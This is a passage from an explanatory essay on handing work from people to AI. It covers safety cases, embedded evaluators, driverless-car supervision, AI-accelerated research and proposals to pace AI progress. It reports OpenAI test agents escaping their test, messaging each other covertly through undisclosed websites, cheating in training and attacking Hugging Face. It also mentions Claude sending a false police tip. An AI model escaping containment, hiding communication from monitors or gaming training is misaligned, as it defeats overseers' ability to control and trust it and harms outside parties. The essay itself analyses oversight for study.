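OpenAI wants the evidence to take the form of *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as organised arguments, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case states a claim, explains why the claim should hold and gives evidence for each part of the explanation. For example, if the insurer wanted to let agents pay policyholders, it might claim that no agent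 can send more than $10,000 without a person's approval. It would then have to show how the limit works, what happened when testers tried to break it, and who would notice if it failed.

A safety case for the ExploitGym tests would presumably have claimed that agents couldn't communicate or reach the internet. When the team saw them doing both in late May, it would have had evidence that the claim was false and a clear reason to stop. But this works only if the people monitoring the agents know what the safety case claims. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are still more of a goal than a requirement.

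The power to stop a release lies mostly inside the company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that many companies' safety policies set conditions for halting development or deployment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a group of internal safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations and that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The shelved model and the training pauses show that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes accept a delay, but not what would happen if the safety group wanted to stop a release that the leaders considered essential to the company.

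### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposed in an essay that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Banks already have resident examiners of this kind.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

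OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The plan also includes rules on conflicts of interest.

An evaluator present all year could have seen the May observation, the June alert and the July repair, and might have connected them. The Hugging Face investigators arrived after the attack and studied mainly one week. But the evaluators Amodei describes would check and report, not block a release. Banks take an examiner's findings seriously because a regulator can act on them. AI evaluators mostly have to rely on publicity and on the company's wish to keep its promises. They also depend on the company for access, so they could again face the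 pressure that Wijk and colleagues described.

### Failures missing from the record

The public record contains only failures that somebody detected and disclosed. Suppose two companies' agents each misbehave 100 times in a year. One company detects and reports 80 incidents, and the other 20. The second company looks four times safer, although it knows far less about its own models.

The record of the Hugging Face incident was incomplete even after OpenAI's disclosures. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online guide to the attack, quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had communicated through more than ten previously undisclosed websites. Six groups of independent investigators contributed to that finding, and one researcher counted 18 such sites. OpenAI also saw how the agents' cheating and unauthorised messages had increased during training only after it improved its monitor with the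 benefit of hindsight.

According to the same guide, METR found no evidence that any of the roughly 1,200 agents had tried to warn a person, although at least three had considered it.

Europe's reporting rules might not cover the research model that caused most of the damage, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's current policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This should make more failures public, but the company still chooses what to publish.

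A method biologists use to count animals they can't all see might help estimate how many incidents go unfound. Suppose a company's monitors find 40 incidents and outside evaluators, searching separately, find 30, with 12 on both lists. The evaluators found 12 of the company's 40, or 30%. If they also found about 30% of all incidents, there would be about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 58, so both groups would have missed about 42.

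The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. That is probably false for AI incidents, because both searches would find agents that openly describe what they are doing and could miss agents that hide it. The true number would then be higher than the estimate.

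## What driverless cars show about partial autonomy

Serious car crashes are harder to miss than a software agent's misbehaviour, because they leave wrecked vehicles, injured people and police reports. Driving is also the longest public trial of replacing human operators in stages. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in 2026 Waymo's cars carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

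The car industry describes the stages with a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| SAE level | What the automation does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Helps with either steering or speed | Drives |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches all the time and takes over when needed |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Can stop watching, but must take over when asked |
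| 4 | Drives under certain conditions | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

Cars with Level 3 systems are very rare, and Level 5 cars don't exist yet.

A company can move up this scale by selling driver assistance to the public and letting it do more of the driving over time, as Tesla has. Or it can build a car that drives itself in a small area and then widen the area, as Waymo has. Both strategies require people to supervise unfinished software. Tesla's customers do this during everyday driving, while companies using the second strategy have trained employees do it during testing.

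### The death in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing on fixed routes in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

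The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and ignored her earlier positions each time it switched, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but held back from braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take over. By then it was too late to avoid her, and Uber had designed the car not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe.

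This design relied on an attentive operator, but the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding.

Uber had also removed other safeguards. About five months earlier, after a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, it had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Together, these decisions left one person as the last safeguard, and Uber rarely checked the video that would have shown whether its operators were watching the road.

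Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they often met jaywalkers, and their training covered jaywalking, yet the software couldn't predict that a pedestrian might cross in the middle of a block. A good supervisor can keep such a fault out of the crash record by always taking over before it causes a crash.

After the crash, Uber put the second operator back, installed cameras that raised an alert when an operator looked away, and kept its tests below 25 mph. It also changed the software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

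### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot is a Level 2 system that keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reviewed 956 reported crashes that were initially alleged to have involved Autopilot. It set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal.

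NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of the 109 crashes with good enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for more than ten. In a group of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

These drivers had met Tesla's own requirements for driver attention. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between a system that did much of the driving and weak checks on the driver. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which discouraged drivers from staying involved. Competing systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed steering. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier", so at least some of the danger came from Tesla's design rather than from Level 2 automation itself.

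In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, about two million, to improve the warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, but opened another to find out whether the fix worked. It has since begun investigating Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system, which also needs supervision. Electrek reports that this investigation concerns a failure to warn drivers when glare or fog blinds the cameras.

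### Is the middle stage the most dangerous?

Better software can make a supervised car more dangerous if the driver relaxes so much that more mistakes go uncaught. Suppose an early version makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and a driver who expects trouble catches 99% of them. One mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. The next version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has relaxed and catches half. Now one gets through every 20,000 miles, so the car is five times as dangerous even though its software makes a tenth as many mistakes. If the driver still caught only half, mistakes would have to become another five times rarer for the car to be as safe as the early version.

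The figures are invented, but the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when the failures are rare.

Neither investigation shows that Level 2 driving is more dangerous overall than driving without assistance. NHTSA studied crashes, so it didn't count mistakes that drivers corrected in time to avoid one. It also couldn't determine how often Teslas crashed with Autopilot on, because Tesla mostly received data about crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

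The ideal test would compare the same software with and without a supervisor. A study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, comes close. It counted 89 Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police, 25 of them while a person was supervising. But the study doesn't give the number of supervised miles, so we can't compare the crash rates.

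The investigations showed that supervision failed repeatedly in the stage that relied on it most. Even if we can't rank the stages by danger, this is a reason to spend as little time as possible in that stage, or to invest heavily in keeping supervisors alert.

### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, Austin in 2024 and later Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

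| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

We get these intervals from Waymo's crash counts by treating the human rates as exact. The first interval is wide because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

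The human benchmark comes from police records for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Waymo adjusts it for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the injury rate because about 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo did this study of its own cars, but it publishes the data and has described the methods in peer-reviewed papers. Independent results are similar. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there were few crashes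 to count.

The comparison leaves out freeways and covers no city that gets much snow, and Waymo can't adjust it for the time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's cars could be safer than average and still less safe than a careful driver. Some Waymo cars also have nobody inside to be injured. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger. But an empty car can still injure people outside it, and its airbags still deploy, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

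People also still help the cars. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, it can send a request for information to a remote worker. This job is very different from watching the road for hours, because the worker answers a specific question and the car doesn't rely on them to notice danger.

The most encouraging result for gradual substitution is that Waymo's safety advantage held as it expanded. An early comparison at 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. At 38 times the mileage and in more cities, the figure is 82%. The methods changed somewhat in between, but what Waymo learned in its first cities seems to have worked in later ones.

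### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next day Cruise met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits. According to the DMV's suspension order (2023), the video the officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

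Before the suspension, the DMV had taken the smaller step of asking Cruise to halve its fleet after an incident with a fire engine, InsideEVs reports. Even the suspension returned Cruise to an earlier stage instead of ending its work, because Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

A regulator can therefore reverse a stage within days of getting clear evidence. The DMV could do so because driverless operation needed a permit, the rules let it act immediately, there was an earlier stage to go back to, and the city could manage without Cruise's taxis.

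But the DMV depended on Cruise for the evidence and took 11 days to get the full video. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The suspension also badly hurt the company, which removed its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff (Fortune, 2024). A company that expects such losses has a strong reason to hide failures, so a regulator needs its own access to the company's records.

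### What a clean record proves

A company with no serious accidents may be safe, or it may not have driven far enough to have one. If an accident happens at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. So n miles without an accident rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above

3 / n

The insurer's 60-week wait for a coding error that occurs about every 20 weeks follows the same rule.

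The RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this calculation to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles.

Uber's record in Tempe was far too short to be reassuring. If each of the 50,000 trips covered the full 11.2-mile loop, its cars had driven about 560,000 miles there. Even with no deaths, that distance would have ruled out only death rates more than about 500 times that of human drivers.

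Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but the calculation doesn't apply to it directly. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately. It also combines miles from all its software versions. If a new version drives differently, the old miles are weaker evidence about it and should count only in part.

Driverless car companies can't log hundreds of millions of miles before their first deployment, so they use a short clean record to justify the next, larger one. Researchers call this "confidence bootstrapping". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites an argument that the practice is inevitable, along with a statistical method for limiting the risk at each step.

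The 3/n rule shows why the size of the step matters. If a fleet has driven a million miles without a serious accident, its true rate could still be three per million miles. At that rate, it would have three accidents on average in the next million miles, but 0.3 in the next 100,000. Similarly, after 10,000 correct payments, the insurer's AI agent could still make three serious errors in the next 10,000, or 300 in the next million.

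### What carries over to general AI

The findings about supervisors probably apply well beyond cars, since they agree with Anthropic's experiment on permission requests. The insurer could also adapt Waymo's strategy by letting agents settle small windscreen claims in one state by themselves, instead of asking staff to watch agents handle every kind of claim. It could compare the results with a human team's, and then add other claims. Employees would keep full responsibility for everything else, and so would keep their skills.

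This approach works only if the system stays within its approved limits. A car approved for Phoenix can't drive to Boston, and a crash there affects only one street, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of their test and attacked Hugging Face. Cars with the same software fault also don't normally help one another exploit it.

Car accidents also range from minor to fatal. Deaths are still too rare to measure for Waymo, but it can count scrapes, airbag deployments and injuries and compare its record with that of human drivers. Some AI failures may also have minor versions. For instance, companies could count how often agents try to get past a restriction and see whether the rate falls. But a system that misbehaves only when it could succeed, as critics of gradual substitution fear, would not show up in that count. Gradual disempowerment might not produce any accidents to count.

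If a catastrophe has no smaller version, the only track record is the number of years without one. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3,000 such years to show that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 a year, and the AI systems would have to stay the same throughout.

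## Whether steps stay small and reversible

Waymo controls the size of its steps by choosing where its cars may drive. A firm that moves work from people to AI can likewise choose how many tasks to move at a time, but two steps that move the same number of tasks can have very different effects.

### The last hundredth of the work

Suppose AI does a share s of the work k times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed. A job that used to take one day now takes (1 − s) + s/k days, so total speed rises by a factor of

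1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program will run with more processors. The table applies it to a job that used to take people 1,000 hours, with AI that works 100 times as fast.

| AI's share of the work | Hours spent by people | Hours spent by AI | Total hours | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 505 | 2 times |
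| 90% | 100 | 9 | 109 | 9 times |
| 99% | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 50 times |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 times |

A firm that moves one percentage point of its work to AI each month gets only 2% faster when it goes from 50% to 51%, but doubles its speed when it goes from 99% to 100%. That last step speeds the firm up by the same factor as moving the first half of the work.

The pressure to remove people therefore grows as fewer of them remain. When AI does 99% of the work, the 1% left to people takes half the total time. In the insurer's software department, that 1% would probably be the approvals people still give at stage 4, so the firm would gain the most speed by removing the people who provide the last human check.

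The last step can also grow without the firm automating any more of its work. If AI is only 10 times as fast as people, handing over the final 1% of the work makes the firm 9% faster, but if AI is 1,000 times as fast, it makes the firm 11 times as fast. If an insurer stopped at 99% and only installed each new model, its remaining step would get bigger every year.

Real gains will usually be smaller, because some delays are outside the agents' control. An insurer, for example, can't settle a claim until the customer sends in the documents. The formula also assumes that people's share of the work takes as long as before. Chen and Stratton found that code reviews took longer once firms adopted agents, so people may become the bottleneck sooner than the table suggests.

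### AI research done by AI

In most firms, the speed of the AI depends on what suppliers sell, but an AI company can use its own models to help build faster and better ones. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

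METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed more in late 2025.

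The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are handled, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

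The case that progress has sped up is weaker without Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the recent unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in Mowshowitz's view, rules out that argument.

A doubling of progress implies that AI is speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

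1. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in the work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9.
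3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough guess is that researchers now have to be working about 10 times as fast as they would without AI.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but they may not be good judges of this. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly because its sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

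Cotra's second step also suggests that removing the last researchers would have a smaller effect than the table implies. If removing them doubled the speed of research work, algorithms would improve only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), because the company would have no more chips for experiments than before. This offers some reassurance about a single step, but less about a series, because each better model speeds up work on the next. Cotra's simplest extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year.

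A company might not notice an important step until after it has taken it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. Before its share offering, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The review was published in November. At double the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress between mid-July and then.

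### The November forecasts

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, to change its dates sharply. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly moved. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. By the bottleneck formula, the company would then have a strong reason to remove the remaining people.

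They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, put it in February 2027.

These methods aren't independent, because most rely on recent data from Anthropic. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' main model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, but they think METR's report implies that it was. They aren't sure why the model was wrong, which is a reason to distrust the exact dates, although this time it underestimated the speed of progress.

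### The case that adoption stays slow

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposing case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades. Factory owners took about forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, people have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, and regulations often require them to.

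Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system's capability matters less than the power people give it. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI by specifying tasks, auditing results and restricting what systems can do. This kind of control doesn't require a person to approve every action, so the poor results of approval prompts don't refute their view.

The bottleneck formula partly supports them. If people keep half the work in a hospital, even infinitely fast AI can at most double the hospital's speed. Driverless cars have also spread slowly. Waymo's project began in 2009 and still serves only some American cities.

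The argument is weakest for AI companies. They develop the technology, employ the people who use it and need nobody's permission to adopt it for research. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as a hospital taking twenty years to adopt AI, does not slow them down. In about fifteen months, Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

Slow adoption could make later steps bigger. If a hospital waits ten years while models improve and then replaces its software all at once, its staff will have had no experience with the models in between. The wait makes the hospital safer only if somebody uses the time to test newer systems or learn from other hospitals' mistakes.

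In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that current AI was a normal technology, that much stronger AI would not be if it arrived soon, and that governments should watch for a secret burst of AI-driven progress. They therefore disagree mainly about how close such AI is. METR's findings, which came after both essays, favour the forecasters on this question, but only for well-specified tasks.

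### Proposals to slow the steps down

In September 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei considered today's models worth studying and argued that "even an extra year or two" before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

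The essay proposed that democratic governments and companies agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei's speed limit is meant to prevent models from building their successors, one after another, with no person involved or able to understand the process. AI companies have used AI in small parts of their research for years, so a law has to specify which uses it restricts. Amodei suggests requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

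Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for capabilities research. Anthropic has also delayed *pretraining*, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, not in response to an incident. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work.

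Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and adds that this is probably slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so most of the improvements planned for the next model will be ready anyway.

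Waiting periods do more because they apply to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the extra effect is small because researchers spend each wait using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

Another proposal is to limit how companies use their chips instead of limiting models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how they use their computing power and an auditor to check the figures. Companies would use at most 15% of that power for capabilities research and could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

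| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to AI that matches the best researchers, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
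| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to AI that matches the best researchers, 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an AI-driven burst of progress (Larsen and Dean) |

All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. But Cotra's reasoning also supports the view that a cap on computing power for capabilities research would slow progress more than a wait. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on this research. If work and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve the pace of algorithmic progress, however good the company's AI researchers were.

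Some of these measures have benefits beyond the days of delay they add. Anthropic wanted its six weeks to improve security and alignment. If it makes its weights much harder to steal, it will have used the time well even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. A waiting period also gives people time to examine a model before it helps build the next one.

Two weeks is short for that purpose, judging by earlier failures. At OpenAI, the alert that exposed the Hugging Face attack came 11 days after the agents set up their new message board, so a 14-day wait might have been just long enough. Anthropic took about two months to find and report the false tip that Claude sent to the police. A 60- to 90-day wait would have been long enough for both.

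Some critics think the approach does not go far enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Lifland would prefer that companies pause now while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown, because making superintelligent AI safe could take many years.

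Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The one- to two-year slowdown he hopes for would therefore use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held China back.

### Who should set the pace?

Days after the first essay, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that AI companies shouldn't set the speed of their own industry. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to Anthropic's commercial aims. The proposals would also require rivals to adopt practices that Anthropic already has and could revise whenever they became inconvenient.

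Karpf doubts that evaluators based inside AI companies would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn the same, their pay will probably come from people invested in AI. The law requires banks, but not AI companies, to let examiners in.

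Amodei partly addresses this in the second essay. He now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every leading AI company, and he wants governments to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release. But until such a law exists, Anthropic alone decides whether to keep its 14-day wait, and rivals can ignore it.

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy of leading by example a "race to the top". He concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, which is a bad trade-off if those practices are still inadequate.

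The training delay is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a real setback. It is weaker evidence that the company would accept a longer delay, which could make it lose its lead.

### What makes a step hard to take back

A large step is less dangerous if people can reverse it. In theory, the insurer can always turn its agents off and give the claims back to people, but it needs people who know how to handle claims.

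Suppose the insurer once had 800 claims handlers, and an experienced handler can train one newcomer in six months, after which both can train others. Rebuilding the team would take two years if the insurer had kept 80 handlers, and three and a half if it had kept 10. The all-human team that handles a random tenth of claims for comparison would therefore also be a useful reserve. If every insurer has automated, there may be few experienced handlers left to hire.

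The old team may also be too small for the new business. If cheap AI has let the insurer take on five times as many customers, all 800 handlers could deal with only a fifth of the claims. Other departments will also depend on the AI's speed and low cost. Sales may have promised decisions within a minute, and finance may have set prices that don't cover human wages.

Contracts make going back slower and more expensive. The insurer might owe its AI supplier two more years of fees, for example, or have given up the offices where its handlers worked. If it goes back to people alone and raises its prices, it will also lose customers to competitors that don't. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by ordering every insurer to go back, but then insurers would all be trying to hire the same few people.

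Most of these obstacles grow while the AI is working well, because an insurer wouldn't dismiss its old team or promise one-minute decisions during a troubled trial. So if a serious fault takes five years to appear, the insurer will be least able to respond when it does.

In AI research, a company can switch back to last month's model in an afternoon, but its researchers won't forget what the new model discovered. They may already have used the new model's code throughout their systems and its ideas to train the next model. If they later find that the model was misaligned, they will have to work out which of its contributions they can trust. A waiting period helps by giving people time to find the problem before the model contributes anything.

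### Organisations that went back

Some organisations have returned automated work to people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept using the assistant alongside the new recruits, so it only partly reversed this step.

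The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts more quickly. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The workers' union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to deal with them. The bank apologised in August and let the staff keep their jobs. Reversing was easy because only a few weeks had passed and the bank could still keep the people who knew the work.

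Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how expensive a late reversal can be. From 2015 the government automated much of the search for welfare overpayments, which officials had checked case by case. The software was simple and used no AI. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so it could calculate false debts for people with irregular earnings.

The government stopped relying on these averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. It refunded or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion in debts, affecting over 400,000 people, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. These measures could not reverse all the harm, as some of those affected had died by suicide.

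Turning off the calculation was always technically easy. The royal commission that investigated the scheme found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might be unlawful without new legislation. Officials went ahead anyway, and for years ministers defended the scheme and the savings they expected from it.

Klarna changed course on its own, but the bank did so under pressure from a union, and the Australian government under pressure from a court. A regulator sent the driverless car company Cruise back to testing with safety drivers. Few outsiders can put similar pressure on an AI company that automates its own research. Evaluators embedded in the company can publish a warning, but they can't order it to put people back in charge of the work.
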